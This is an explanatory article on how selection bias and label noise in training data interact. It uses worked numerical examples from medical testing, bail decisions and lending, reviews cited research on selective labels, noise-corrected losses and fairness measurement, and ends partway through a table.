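# Selection bias and label noise in training data: how they compound and how corrected losses treat them

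## Labels, selection and noise: the basic setting

Classification is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to sort cases into categories from examples that someone has already categorized. The category assigned to an example is its label. A bank might label past loans as repaid or defaulted, and a hospital might label past patients as having a disease or not. A program trained on these records then predicts the label of a new loan or patient.

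Many training datasets have both selection bias and label noise. Selection bias arises when labels exist only for the cases that someone chose to test, lend to, hire or investigate, and those cases differ from the rest. Label noise means that some of the labels are wrong. Researchers have mostly studied the two faults separately and devised separate remedies, but correcting one can make a model worse if the other remains.

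### Training by average loss

To train a classifier, a developer picks a family of functions f and a loss ℓ, a number that measures how far a prediction misses a label. With two categories the label is 1 for positive (ill, in default) and 0 for negative. The 0–1 loss charges 1 for a wrong prediction and nothing for a right one. Where f gives a probability, developers usually prefer the log loss, which is −ln f(x) if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − f(x)) if it is 0. A forecast of 0.9 then costs 0.11 when the label is 1 and 2.30 when it is 0. The training program searches the family for the function with the smallest average loss over the n examples:

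(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation chooses the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training examples. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) ranks it as the most important paradigm for learning. The average is an estimate of the expected loss over all the cases the classifier will meet, which nobody can compute. With enough examples drawn independently from that same population, the two are close.

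If 30 of 100 examples with identical features carry the label 1, the forecast with the lowest average log loss for them is 0.30. A sufficiently flexible classifier trained with log loss therefore reproduces the frequency of 1s among the labelled examples for each combination of features. If some labels are wrong, it reproduces a wrong frequency. If the labelled people with certain features differ from the unlabelled people with the same features, it reproduces a frequency that holds only for the labelled ones. A simpler classifier, which cannot fit every kind of case at once, has the further weakness that it best fits the kind most common among the labelled examples.

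Testing the classifier on held-out records from the same data does not reveal these problems, because those records have the same gaps and errors.

### Three data sets with both faults

Many American courts give judges a risk score to help them decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes both selection bias and label noise in the records behind such scores. A defendant in jail cannot fail to appear in court and has little chance to commit a new crime, so the records do not show what that person would have done at home. For defendants whom the judge released, developers often use re-arrest in place of new crime, but arrests depend on what people report and how heavily the police patrol an area. The records therefore label someone who offends and escapes arrest as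 0 and someone arrested by mistake as 1.

Lending has the same structure. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company whose loan officers approved or refused each application. Repayment records could show whether a model was right to refuse an applicant whom the officers had approved, but not whether it was right to approve one whom they had refused, because there was no loan. Labels that exist only because an earlier decision allowed the outcome to be seen are called selective labels. The labels that do exist can also be wrong, as when a clerk posts a payment to the wrong account and a good loan is recorded as a default. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, cite estimates of around 5% encoding errors in real-world databases.

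Doctors order a blood test mostly for patients who have symptoms or belong to an at-risk group, so most healthy-looking people have no result. The test also misses some people who have the disease and flags some who do not.

### Notation and a running example

X denotes the recorded features of a case, and Y denotes its true label, the outcome the model is meant to predict, which may remain unknown. The recorded label Ỹ is the label in the data set. The labelling indicator S equals 1 if the case received a label and 0 otherwise. The labelling probability e(x), also called the propensity, is the chance that a case with features x receives a label. The false-positive rate α is the chance that a true 0 is recorded as a 1, and the false-negative rate β is the chance that a true 1 is recorded as a 0.

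The developer wants P(Y = 1 | X = x), the true frequency of positives among people with features x. Training on the records yields P(Ỹ = 1 | X = x, S = 1), which differs because label noise replaces Y with Ỹ and selection bias adds the condition S = 1.

Suppose a health service uses recorded facts, such as age and medical history, to sort its 10,000 patients into a low-risk group and a high-risk group. Its doctors test a fifth of the low-risk group and four fifths of the high-risk group.

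| | Low-risk | High-risk | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Share truly positive | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| People truly positive | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Labelling probability e(x) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| People tested | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| False-positive rate α | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| False-negative rate β | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For simplicity, this setup assumes that within a risk group, the choice of whom to test is unrelated to who is ill, and that the test is equally accurate in both groups. The other 6,800 people have no label, which is different from having the label 0.

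### Where the two problems come from

In economics, Heckman (1977, journal version 1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, studied wages that are recorded only for women who have jobs. The average wage among these women contains an extra term that depends on what made them likely to work, and leaving this term out of a regression biases the estimated effects of other variables. Having children may then appear to lower a woman's wage when it only affects whether she takes a job. In statistics, Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out the weakest general conditions under which an analyst may ignore the process that makes data missing. In learning theory, Leslie Valiant had already studied examples that an adversary may corrupt when Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, introduced a simple model of independent random mistakes in the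 labels. They illustrate it with a new customs official learning to recognise smugglers, whose searches sometimes miss a stash or find contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's luggage. The official searches every traveller during the learning phase, so there is no selection, and Angluin and Laird assume that the examples are drawn reliably and only the labelling is faulty. Selection would enter if the official searched only travellers who looked suspicious, as happens at a real customs post.

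### How labels go missing

The classification of missing data into three kinds comes from Rubin's work. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates it with a weighing scale. If the battery runs out, the lost readings have nothing to do with the objects on the scale, and the data are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, and someone has recorded the surface each time, the data are missing at random. If it fails more often for heavy objects, the data are missing not at random, because the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, say that writers have used "missing at random" inconsistently, so we need to define what it means for labels.

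Labels are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of receiving one. In the running example, that would mean choosing 3,200 of the 10,000 people at random. The labelled people would then resemble the full group, apart from chance differences, and the only drawback would be a smaller sample.

Labels are missing at random if labelling depends only on recorded features, so that P(S = 1 | X = x, Y = y) = e(x) for both values of y. The health service's labels are missing at random because testing depends only on the risk group, which is on record. Tested low-risk people are positive as often as untested low-risk people. But high-risk people are overrepresented among those tested, making up half of them and only a fifth of the population.

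Labels are missing not at random if labelling also depends on the true label, or on something unrecorded that is related to it. Suppose the doctors test the low-risk patients who look unwell. The tested low-risk patients will then be ill more often than the untested ones, and nothing recorded in the data will explain the difference. This problem is likely when people decide which cases get labelled. Loan officers, in D'Amour's account, may weigh "intangibles" that nobody writes down, and Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge's impression of a defendant's demeanour. The computer-science methods listed in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) nevertheless assume that the recorded features account for the decision. The labelled data cannot show whether this assumption holds, because checking it would require the missing labels. An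 analyst can look for more data on why the labels are missing, or recompute the results under several guesses about the missing labels and see how much the results change.

Overlap is a separate condition. It requires every kind of case to have some chance of receiving a label, so e(x) must be above zero for every x. In the running example, the lowest value of e(x) is 0.20. If the doctors had tested no low-risk people, reweighting could not recover the rate of illness among them. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, consider overlap often reasonable where a model supports human decisions, since cases where the decision is already clear normally go through a different administrative procedure. The argument is weaker for a lender that refuses everyone below a fixed credit score and wants to know whether the cut-off is too high.

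### How labels go wrong

Wrong labels are common even in data that researchers treat as clean. Studies cited in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) suggest that roughly 5% of labels in real-world data sets are incorrect, and they find errors in MNIST and ImageNet, two standard image collections. The damage depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number.

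Uniform noise flips every label with the same probability η, whatever the case, so that α = β = η. This is the noise in Angluin and Laird's customs example, and they require η to be below one half, since at one half the labels carry no information. Uniform noise is surprisingly mild. Let R be the share of cases that a classifier gets wrong. It disagrees with the recorded label if it is wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability (1 − η)R, or if it is right and the label is wrong, with probability η(1 − R). The sum is

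η + (1 − 2η)R

With η = 0.2, a classifier that errs on 10% of cases disagrees with 26% of the recorded labels, and one that errs on 20% disagrees with 32%, so the better classifier still ranks higher. Diochnos stresses that any uniform rate below one half preserves this ranking, so a developer who only wants the fewest mistakes can minimise the 0–1 loss on the noisy labels without correcting for the noise.

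Learning from noisy labels takes more data. For a finite set of candidate rules that includes the correct one, the number of examples in the standard guarantee grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the assumed upper limit on the noise. When that limit is 40%, the number is 25 times what it is for clean labels. Noise also distorts estimated probabilities at any sample size. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a group in which 10% are truly positive shows 26% positive labels.

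Class-conditional noise has a separate rate for each true label, the α and β of the running example, but the rates do not vary with the features. Guerdan and colleagues use this model, and in it a group with a true positive rate p shows a recorded rate of

α + (1 − α − β)p

The recorded rate rises with the true rate as long as α + β is below 1, as is usually required, so one of the two rates may exceed one half. However, the recorded labels can rank classifiers differently from the true labels. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.30, a group in which 60% are truly positive has 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 46% positive labels. Predicting 1 for everyone in the group is therefore better than predicting 0 on the true labels but worse on the recorded ones. The recorded rate reaches 50% only when the true rate is two thirds, so a classifier trained on these labels with the 0–1 loss predicts the wrong label for every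 group with a true rate between 50% and 67%. Noise-corrected losses, which adjust the loss so that its average over the label errors equals the loss on true labels, undo this shift if α and β are known.

Under instance-dependent noise, the error rates depend on the features as well as the true label. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes the distribution of the recorded label as P(Ỹ | X, Y). For example, a radiologist mislabels faint tumours more often than obvious ones. In the bail records, an offence is more likely to lead to an arrest where the police patrol more, so β is lower there.

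Frénay and Kabán name the three patterns after the missing-data terms: noise completely at random, at random and not at random. These names can mislead, because labels are missing at random when their absence depends only on observed data, whereas noise "at random" depends on the true label, which is unobserved. The descriptive names (uniform, class-conditional, instance-dependent) are safer.

Instance-dependent noise can also have the same effect as selection. Suppose labels flip with a probability η(x) that varies with the features but is the same for true 1s and true 0s. The calculation for uniform noise then applies at each x separately, and a mistake at x adds 1 − 2η(x) to the classifier's measured error. If 40% of labels are wrong in one region and none in another, a mistake in the noisy region counts one fifth as much as a mistake in the clean one. Under the 0–1 loss, this affects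 the choice of classifier in the same way as collecting only a fifth of the labels from the noisy region.

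## How the choice of whom to label distorts the labels

Even if every recorded label is correct, with no errors in the blood test and no omissions from the court files, the data can mislead a developer because someone chose which cases to label.

### From a decision to a skewed data set

A jailed defendant cannot miss a trial, so a developer can train a bail model only on the files of people a judge considered safe enough to release. But the court will use the model on everyone who comes before it.

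In the running example, doctors tested 1,600 people in each risk group. With an error-free test, 160 of the low-risk people (10%) and 800 of the high-risk people (50%) test positive. That makes 960 positives among the 3,200 people tested, or 30%, although only 18% of the population is ill. The tested share is higher because doctors tested high-risk people at four times the rate of low-risk people.

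Applying the 30% rate to everyone leads to errors. A planner would expect 3,000 of the 10,000 patients to be ill, when 1,800 are. A model that ignores the risk group and gives every patient the same forecast learns 0.30 instead of 0.18. A classifier that predicts 0 for every patient is wrong for 18% of the population but 30% of the labelled cases, so testing it on held-out records greatly overstates its error rate.

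### When the recorded features explain the choice

Within each risk group, the labelled cases still show the true frequency. By Bayes' rule, the frequency of positives among labelled people with features x is

P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | x) × P(S = 1 | x, Y = 1) / P(S = 1 | x)

The fraction at the end is the rate at which doctors test ill people with features x, divided by the rate at which they test anyone with those features. If the doctors choose by risk group alone, the two rates are equal and the fraction is 1. A model that uses the risk group then learns 10% and 50% without any correction, but its estimates are least precise for the kinds of people doctors seldom test.

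Even when decisions depend only on recorded features, some kinds of cases can end up with no labels at all. This lack of overlap occurs, for example, if every loan officer refuses a certain kind of applicant. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard adjustments for selection bias often fail for this kind of data, even when nothing unrecorded influenced the decision. They propose adding such cases to the training data with the label that the experts' shared decision implies, so that the model learns what the experts already seem to know. This is sensible only if the officers agree because they are right. If they share a prejudice, the model will copy it. When it is unclear whether the agreement reflects knowledge or prejudice, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the augmented data to evaluate a model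 instead of training one.

### When the decision-maker saw something unrecorded

Suppose instead that the doctors still test 1,600 of the 8,000 low-risk people but favour those who look unwell, and the file does not record how they look. They test 320 of the 800 who are ill (40%) and 1,280 of the 7,200 who are not (18%). The labelling probability for the group is still 0.20, but the formula now gives 0.10 × 0.40 / 0.20 = 0.20. One in five tested low-risk people is ill, twice the true rate, while only 480 of the 6,400 untested people (7.5%) are ill. The model learns 20% and applies it to everyone in the group, and the mistake does not show in the records.

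At a bail hearing, the distortion would usually run the other way. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and 40 of them would miss their trial if released. A judge who reads people well might release 50, of whom only 10 miss their trial. A model trained on the released defendants puts the risk at 20%, but the risk among the 50 in jail is 60%. If the model then recommends releasing those 50, the judge will appear too harsh, when the judge knew more than the files showed. A judge who jailed 50 people for no good reason might leave the same records of 50 people released and 10 missed trials.

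### The bail studies

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) and proposed a way to compare a model with human decision-makers despite it. Their method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others.

Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of people. A lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss their trial. The strict judge releases 80, and 15 of them miss their trial. An analyst ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by a model's risk score and removes the 10 riskiest, which leaves 80, the same number the strict judge released. If 6 of the 10 removed defendants had missed their trial, 12 of the remaining 80 did. The model then does better than the strict judge, with 12 missed trials against 15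 at the same release rate.

The method uses outcomes only from defendants whom a judge released, so the analyst never has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. It therefore does not matter that the judges acted on information the model lacks. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

Contraction needs many decision-makers who differ in leniency and receive comparable cases. It can assess a model only at release rates below that of the most lenient judge. It also counts the 10 people whom the lenient judge jailed as jailed by the model, so if the model would have released some of them, the result measures the judge and model combined. Contraction evaluates a finished model and does not repair its training data.

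*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applies this reasoning to bail decisions in New York City, relying on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In one simulation, ranking defendants by predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The researchers also considered that judges may care about more than the outcome the model predicts, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequity. Crime fell in every category, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

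These figures are less reliable than a contraction estimate. Jailing the same number of people but choosing them differently means releasing some defendants whom the judges jailed, and no record shows how those defendants would have behaved. The figures therefore depend on an estimate of how often they would have misbehaved, which is too low if the judges had good reasons for jailing them that the data don't include.

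To test whether judges use their private information well, the economist Ashesh Rambachan later examined 758,027 pretrial decisions from New York City, as Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. He found that the decisions of at least 32% of the judges were inconsistent with maximising expected utility, that is, with choosing the option with the best average result given the judge's own aims. The data do not rule out that the other judges weighed the risks sensibly.

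### When the model chooses its own labels

A lender that replaces its officers with a model still has selective labels. The model scores each applicant, the lender accepts those above a threshold, and only they have repayment records. The lender then retrains the model on those records and repeats the process. Selection now depends only on the recorded features used to compute the score, but overlap fails because applicants below the threshold have no chance of a label. The model's errors also become one-sided. Retraining can correct the error of accepting people who default, because their defaults appear in the next round of data, but it can't correct the error of refusing people who would have repaid, because the lender never observes what they would have done.

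Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they are used on, as when applicants alter their finances to get a better credit score. Earlier work had shown that, under certain conditions, a developer who keeps retraining on complete data from the latest round will settle on a stable model, one that is the best fit to the population it produces. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved that retraining only on accepted cases can lead as far from that model as the range of permitted models allows, even if the population does not react at all.

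Their proof uses a small example. Each applicant has a feature x equal to 1 or −1, and 90% have −1. Everyone would repay. The model has one parameter θ, between 0 and some upper limit B, and it forecasts a high chance of repayment when θx is large and a low one when θx is very negative. It cannot forecast a high chance for both groups. With complete labels, the best choice is θ = 0, which gives everyone a forecast of one half. But if the lender starts with any θ above 0 and accepts only applicants for whom θx is at least 0, it sees only the 10% with x = 1. They all repay, so the best fit to their records is the largest θ available, B. The next round produces the same data, so the model stays there. With B = 5, its average log loss over all applicants is about 4.5, compared with 0.69 for θ = 0, and the lender rejects 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid.

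Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping refused applicants in the training data and assigning them a worst-case loss based on a range of possible repayment rates. They proved that repeated training then stays within a bounded distance of the stable model, but they did not prove that it converges. The distance shrinks as the lender accepts more people or narrows the range.

The experiment simulated a lending market using credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. An applicant's credit score rose or fell after each round, depending on the chance of repayment. The worst-case method came closest to a model trained with every label. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost no better than training on only the latest accepted applicants. A doubly robust estimator, which combines weighting with imputed labels, diverged, perhaps because a fixed threshold leaves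 some applicants with no chance of acceptance.

The worst-case method has to assume a limit on how quickly the repayment rate can change between similar applicants. In the main experiments the lender knew this limit, and the results changed only modestly when its figure was off by as much as 50%. A real lender with a fixed threshold could not learn the limit from accepted applicants alone and would have to accept some people at random, at a cost.

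*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies how a decision-maker, such as a lender, should balance the cost of such exploration against later gains. In the simplest case, where the decision-maker ignores differences between applicants, the best policy is to accept applicants as long as their estimated prospects are above a threshold that becomes stricter as labels accumulate. The threshold starts lower because early labels can improve many later decisions.

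### Measuring fairness on the accepted cases

The same gap in the records distorts fairness checks. A common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in every group. Suppose that in one group a lender accepts 80 of the 100 applicants who would repay, and in another it accepts 40 of 100. The true disparity is 0.40. But if the lender looks only at accepted applicants, its acceptance rate among those who would repay is 100% in both groups. The measured disparity is therefore zero, as it would be under any policy.

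Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo proved this in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026). They also proved more generally that, for two other standards, equal rates of correct decisions and equal rates of qualified people, zero disparity among the accepted does not imply zero disparity in the population. A policy could reach zero disparity among the accepted by accepting people with similar repayment rates from each group, even if the groups' overall repayment rates remained far apart.

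Filling in the missing labels with a prediction helps only if the prediction is accurate for the people who were refused. The error in the measured gap between two groups' repayment rates equals the first group's refusal rate times the predictor's average error on its refused members, minus the same product for the second group. Suppose the predictor understates repayment by 10 percentage points among the refused in both groups, and the lender refuses 60% of one group and 20% of the other. The groups' estimated repayment rates are then 6 and 2 points too low, so the measured gap is off by 4 points even though the predictor's error is the same for both groups.

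Their algorithm limits this error by discouraging policies that make the accepted and refused populations very different, so it accepts more borderline applicants. In a simulated lending market where credit scores rise after repayment and fall after default, four ordinary methods left a true disparity of 0.30 to 0.41 by the equality-of-opportunity standard. The new algorithm left 0.03, and a comparison method given every true label left 0.05. The lender earned less with the fairer algorithm. Starting from 1,000 units, it finished with about 1,246 under the new algorithm and about 1,625 under the method designed only to maximize reward. In a simulation of school admissions, no method reached the target of 0.05, and the new algorithm and the method given every label both left 0.12. The theory requires that anyone the policy might refuse had some chance of acceptance under an earlier version.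 A variant that violated this condition by always refusing applicants with a low score still reached 0.05 in the lending test.

### What the data can settle about accuracy and fairness

Under US employment law, a selection procedure that disproportionately harms one group can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer as well with less harm. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask when selectively labelled data can establish that such an alternative exists. A decision rule is on their fairness–accuracy frontier if no other rule is at least as accurate for each of two groups, at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects.

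If the recorded features account for who received a label, and overlap holds, the data determine the frontier exactly, apart from sampling error. Liu, Molinari and Velez give an estimator for it. A lender meets the first condition by design if it grants loans by a lottery whose odds depend only on recorded features. That condition can fail if staff act on what Liu, Molinari and Velez call "soft information", such as interviews or notes that never reach the data set.

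In that case the accuracy of a rule is known only within a range. They show that the data can still be enough to reject some rules if accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means similar rates of positive decisions in both groups. This kind of fairness can be measured without labels, so missing labels affect only the accuracy estimate.

Suppose the current rule refuses 100 applicants with the same features, but an earlier policy accepted 60 of them, and 55 repaid. The assumption most favorable to the rule is that the other 40 would all have defaulted. Refusing all 100 would then be a mistake in 55 cases, and accepting them all would be a mistake in 45. If any of the 40 would have repaid, refusal does even worse, so either way the rule is less accurate on these applicants than accepting them all. If the earlier policy had accepted only 40, of whom 36 repaid, the same assumption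 about the rest would give 36 mistakes for refusal and 64 for acceptance, and the data could not show that the rule is less accurate.

Liu, Molinari and Velez extend this check to all kinds of applicants at once and include the fairness measure. They only need to fill in each missing label with the current rule's own decision and see whether the rule is then on the frontier. If it is not, they can construct a single alternative that makes fewer mistakes in both groups, whatever the missing labels are, without widening the gap in positive decisions. They have not yet applied the check to real data. The check requires labelled cases with both outcomes among every kind of applicant, so it does not cover a lender that has always refused everyone below a fixed score.

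## How selection and noise change one another

With an error-free test, 30% of the 3,200 people tested in the running example would test positive, compared with 18% of the population. The real test misses 30% of the 960 ill people and flags 10% of the 2,240 healthy ones, so 672 + 224 = 896 people, or 28%, test positive. The test's errors therefore offset a little of the distortion from testing so many high-risk people.

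### Which way noise moves the rate

The recorded rate α + (1 − α − β)p is the sum of the share (1 − β)p that the test catches and the share α(1 − p) that it wrongly flags. This equals p when the false positives and the missed positives cancel out, that is, when α(1 − p) = βp. The rate at which this happens, the fixed point, is

p* = α / (α + β)

In the running example p* is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. In a group where 25% are ill, the test reports the right share of positives even though 15% of the individual results are wrong. For any other group, the recorded rate lies between the true rate and p*:

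recorded rate − p* = (1 − α − β)(p − p*)

The factor 1 − α − β is 0.6 here. The tested people's true rate of 30% is 5 points above the fixed point of 25%, so their recorded rate is 3 points above it, at 28%. Label noise changes the low-risk group's rate from 10% to 16% and the high-risk group's from 50% to 40%, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24.

Whether the test overstates or understates illness depends on who is tested. It understates illness among the people the doctors chose. If they had tested all 10,000 people, the true rate of 18% would have been below the fixed point, and the same test would have given a rate of 20.8%.

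Noise can add to selection bias instead of offsetting it. If the test missed only 5% of ill people, the fixed point would be 67%, and 35.5% of those tested would be positive. This better test would give a figure further from the true 18% than the original test's 28%, because selection and noise would both push the rate up. With the original test, correcting for noise alone would also move the estimate further from the truth, from 28% back to 30%.

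### When error rates carry over to the labelled cases

A developer often takes α and β from outside the training data, for example from a trial of the blood test. To use them, the developer needs to know that they hold for the labelled cases. For someone the doctors did not test, let Ỹ be the result that the test would have given. By Bayes' rule, the false-positive rate among the labelled cases is

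P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 1) = α × P(S = 1 | Y = 0, Ỹ = 1) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0)

The fraction compares how often healthy people with a false positive get into the data with how often healthy people in general do. For missed cases, the corresponding fraction compares ill people whom the test misses with ill people in general. Both error rates are the same in the data as in the population if, among people with the same true label, those whom the test gets wrong are as likely to be in the data as those whom it gets right. Whether they are depends on what drives the selection.

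### Selection on recorded features

If the doctors choose whom to test by risk group and the test is equally accurate in both groups, selection changes the mix of risk groups but not the test's error rates. The test misses 288 of the 960 ill people tested (30%) and wrongly flags 224 of the 2,240 healthy people tested (10%).

Shen, Isenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample*, estimate how much high blood pressure contributes to Alzheimer's disease. The clinical diagnoses in their health records can be wrong. A brain autopsy shows whether a person really had the disease, but only people who consented before they died have one, and they may differ from the rest. Shen and colleagues weight the autopsied people to allow for this. They also use the autopsies to estimate the two error rates of the clinical diagnosis,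 α and β, and divide the effect measured on those diagnoses by 1 − α − β to undo the shrinkage that misdiagnosis causes. They assume that the error rates do not depend on a person's features or blood pressure, in which case it doesn't matter for these rates who consented.

The assumption that misclassification is unrelated to patient characteristics may fail in medical records, as Beesley and Mukherjee (2019) point out in *Statistical inference for association studies using electronic health records*. They also consider it harder to handle misclassification and selection together than either alone.

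Suppose the blood test misses 50% of ill people in the low-risk group and 20% in the high-risk group, perhaps because the illness is usually milder in low-risk people. In the population it would miss 400 of 800 ill low-risk people and 200 of 1,000 ill high-risk people, so β would be 600/1,800, or 0.33. Among those tested it misses 80 of 160 and 160 of 800, so β is 240/960, or 0.25. The general formula, where E stands for an average, is

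β among the labelled = E[e(X)β(X) | Y = 1] / E[e(X) | Y = 1]

This average weights each kind of person by their probability of being labelled. The labelled cases make the test look better than it is if doctors test more often where it is more accurate, and worse if they test more often where it is less accurate.

An auditor who rechecked the tested patients with a perfect test would thus find a miss rate of 0.25. Weighting each patient by 1/e(x) would recover 0.33, the rate for the whole population. But neither rate is right for either group. In the low-risk group, 14% of patients who are tested get a positive result. Correcting this with α = 0.10 and β = 0.25 gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.65, or about 6%, where 10% are ill. The same correction gives 54% for the high-risk group, where 50% are ill. The correction therefore exaggerates the difference between the groups, which the uncorrected labels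 would understate.

### Selection on the true label

Suppose again that the doctors favour low-risk patients who look unwell, and that they test 1,600 people, including 320 of the 800 who are ill. The illness rate is then 20% among those tested, against 10% in the whole group. The test's error rates do not change as long as it is equally accurate for people who look ill and people who do not. It misses 96 of the 320 ill people and flags 128 of the 1,280 healthy ones, so 352 of the 1,600, or 22%, test positive. A developer who knows α and β can correct this to exactly 20%, the true rate among those tested, but that is still twice the rate in the whole group.

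The error rates can change if whatever leads doctors to test a patient also affects the test's accuracy. Suppose half of the 800 ill people have advanced disease, which the test misses 10% of the time, and half have early disease, which it misses 50% of the time. The overall miss rate is still 30%. People with advanced disease look sicker, so the doctors test 240 of them and only 80 of those with early disease. The test then misses 24 + 40 = 64 of the 320 people tested, or 20%. This is the same effect as in the previous section, except that the records don't include the stage of the disease, so no one can weight by it.

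### Selection on the recorded label

Sometimes selection happens after labelling and depends on the label. Many developers balance their training data by discarding examples of the more common class. Epidemiologists do something similar in case-control studies, which include most of the people diagnosed with a rare disease and a small sample of everyone else. Because a diagnosis may be wrong, they are selecting on the recorded label, even if they think of it as the true one.

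Suppose a developer keeps every recorded positive and a fraction k of the recorded negatives. Among true negatives, a share α have the label 1 and all stay. A share 1 − α have the label 0, of which a fraction k stay. The same reasoning applies to true positives, so the new rates are

α′ = α / (α + k(1 − α))

β′ = kβ / (kβ + 1 − β)

Discarding recorded negatives removes healthy people with correct results, which raises the false-positive rate, and ill people whom the test missed, which lowers the false-negative rate. Keeping a fraction k of the recorded negatives divides the odds of a false positive, α/(1 − α), by k and multiplies the odds of a false negative, β/(1 − β), by k. The product of the two odds stays the same. This product is below 1 exactly when α + β is below 1, so discarding records this way cannot push α + β from below 1 to 1 or above.

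The 3,200 test results consist of 896 positives and 2,304 negatives, and 288 of the people with negative results are ill. If the developer keeps all the positives and a quarter of the negatives, 72 ill and 504 healthy people with negative results remain. The data now contain 744 ill people, of whom the test missed 72, so β′ is about 0.10, down from 0.30. They also contain 728 healthy people, of whom the test flagged 224, so α′ is about 0.31, up from 0.10. The test now appears to make mostly false alarms, although most of its errors in the full data were missed illnesses. Balancing the classes exactly, by keeping 896 negatives, would have given α′ = 0.22 and β′ = 0.14.

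The developer may not realise that the rates have changed, since the discarded records were chosen at random within each class and nobody repeated a test. In the reduced data, 61% of people have positive tests. Correcting this with the original rates gives an estimate that (0.61 − 0.10) / 0.60, or 85%, are ill, but the true share is 51%.

Zeng, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference with outcome dependent sampling and mismeasured outcome*, derive what a model learns from such data. Let r(x) be the recorded positive rate for people with features x before sampling, and let s be how many times more likely a recorded positive is to enter the data than a recorded negative. In the example s is 4. The rate after sampling is

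s r(x) / (1 + (s − 1) r(x))

The noise raises the low-risk rate from 10% to 16%, and the sampling then raises it to 43%. The noise lowers the high-risk rate from 50% to 40%, and the sampling then raises it to 73%.

To recover the true rates, a developer must correct for the sampling first and then for the label noise, or correct for both in one step with α′ and β′. Correcting for the noise first, with the original noise rates, can give impossible answers. For the high-risk group, it gives (0.73 − 0.10) / 0.60, or about 105%.

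Heavy sampling also narrows the range of rates the model can learn from. With s = 4, the rates after sampling must lie between 31%, for a group with nobody ill, and 90%, for a group with everybody ill. With s = 100, which is plausible for a rare disease, the range is 92% to 99.6%. Zeng and colleagues warn that a model is then hard to estimate unless the false-positive rate is close to zero. In their application, to alcohol and gout among men in the UK Biobank health study, they cite a false-positive rate of about 5%.

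Case-control sampling does much less harm if the labels are correct. It multiplies the odds of illness by the same s in every group, so the ratio of the odds between groups does not change, and logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds, still estimates each feature's effect correctly. In the running example, the odds of illness are 9 times as high in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group, but the odds of a positive test are only 3.5 times as high, with or without the sampling. The noise causes this bias, and the sampling makes it harder to remove because the error rates known for the population don't apply to the sample.

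*Adjusting for outcome misclassification* (2013) examines this mistake with birth-certificate data on smoking during pregnancy and cleft lip or palate. Adjusting with the population error rates, without allowing for the sampling, can make the odds ratio either too high or too low. The resulting error was small when the records were highly accurate. It grew as their accuracy fell and as accuracy differed more between the groups being compared.

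### Performance measures that do not need the error rates

Another way to describe label errors is to give the share a of recorded positives that are truly negative and the share b of recorded negatives that are truly positive, rather than how often a true negative is labelled 1. In the 3,200 test results, a is 224/896, or 0.25, and b is 288/2,304, or 0.125.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, use this description, which researchers call mutually contaminated distributions. Let P be the distribution of features among true positives and Q the distribution among true negatives. The framework assumes that the recorded positives are a mixture of the two, (1 − a)P + aQ, and the recorded negatives are the mixture bP + (1 − b)Q, with a + b below 1. The share of recorded positives in the data can be anything. Class-conditional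 noise is a special case, in which

a = α(1 − p) / r and b = βp / (1 − r)

where r is the recorded positive rate. Menon and colleagues write α and β for the shares called a and b here, and van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *An Average Classification Algorithm*, warn readers not to confuse them with the noise rates.

Selection on the true label changes the contamination shares but not the noise rates. Selection on the recorded label changes the noise rates but leaves the contamination shares alone, because randomly removing recorded negatives does not change the share of them who are ill. The table gives the rates for the two examples.

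| | Low-risk group, tested at random | Low-risk group, unwell-looking favoured | All 3,200 test results | Same, with a quarter of negatives kept |
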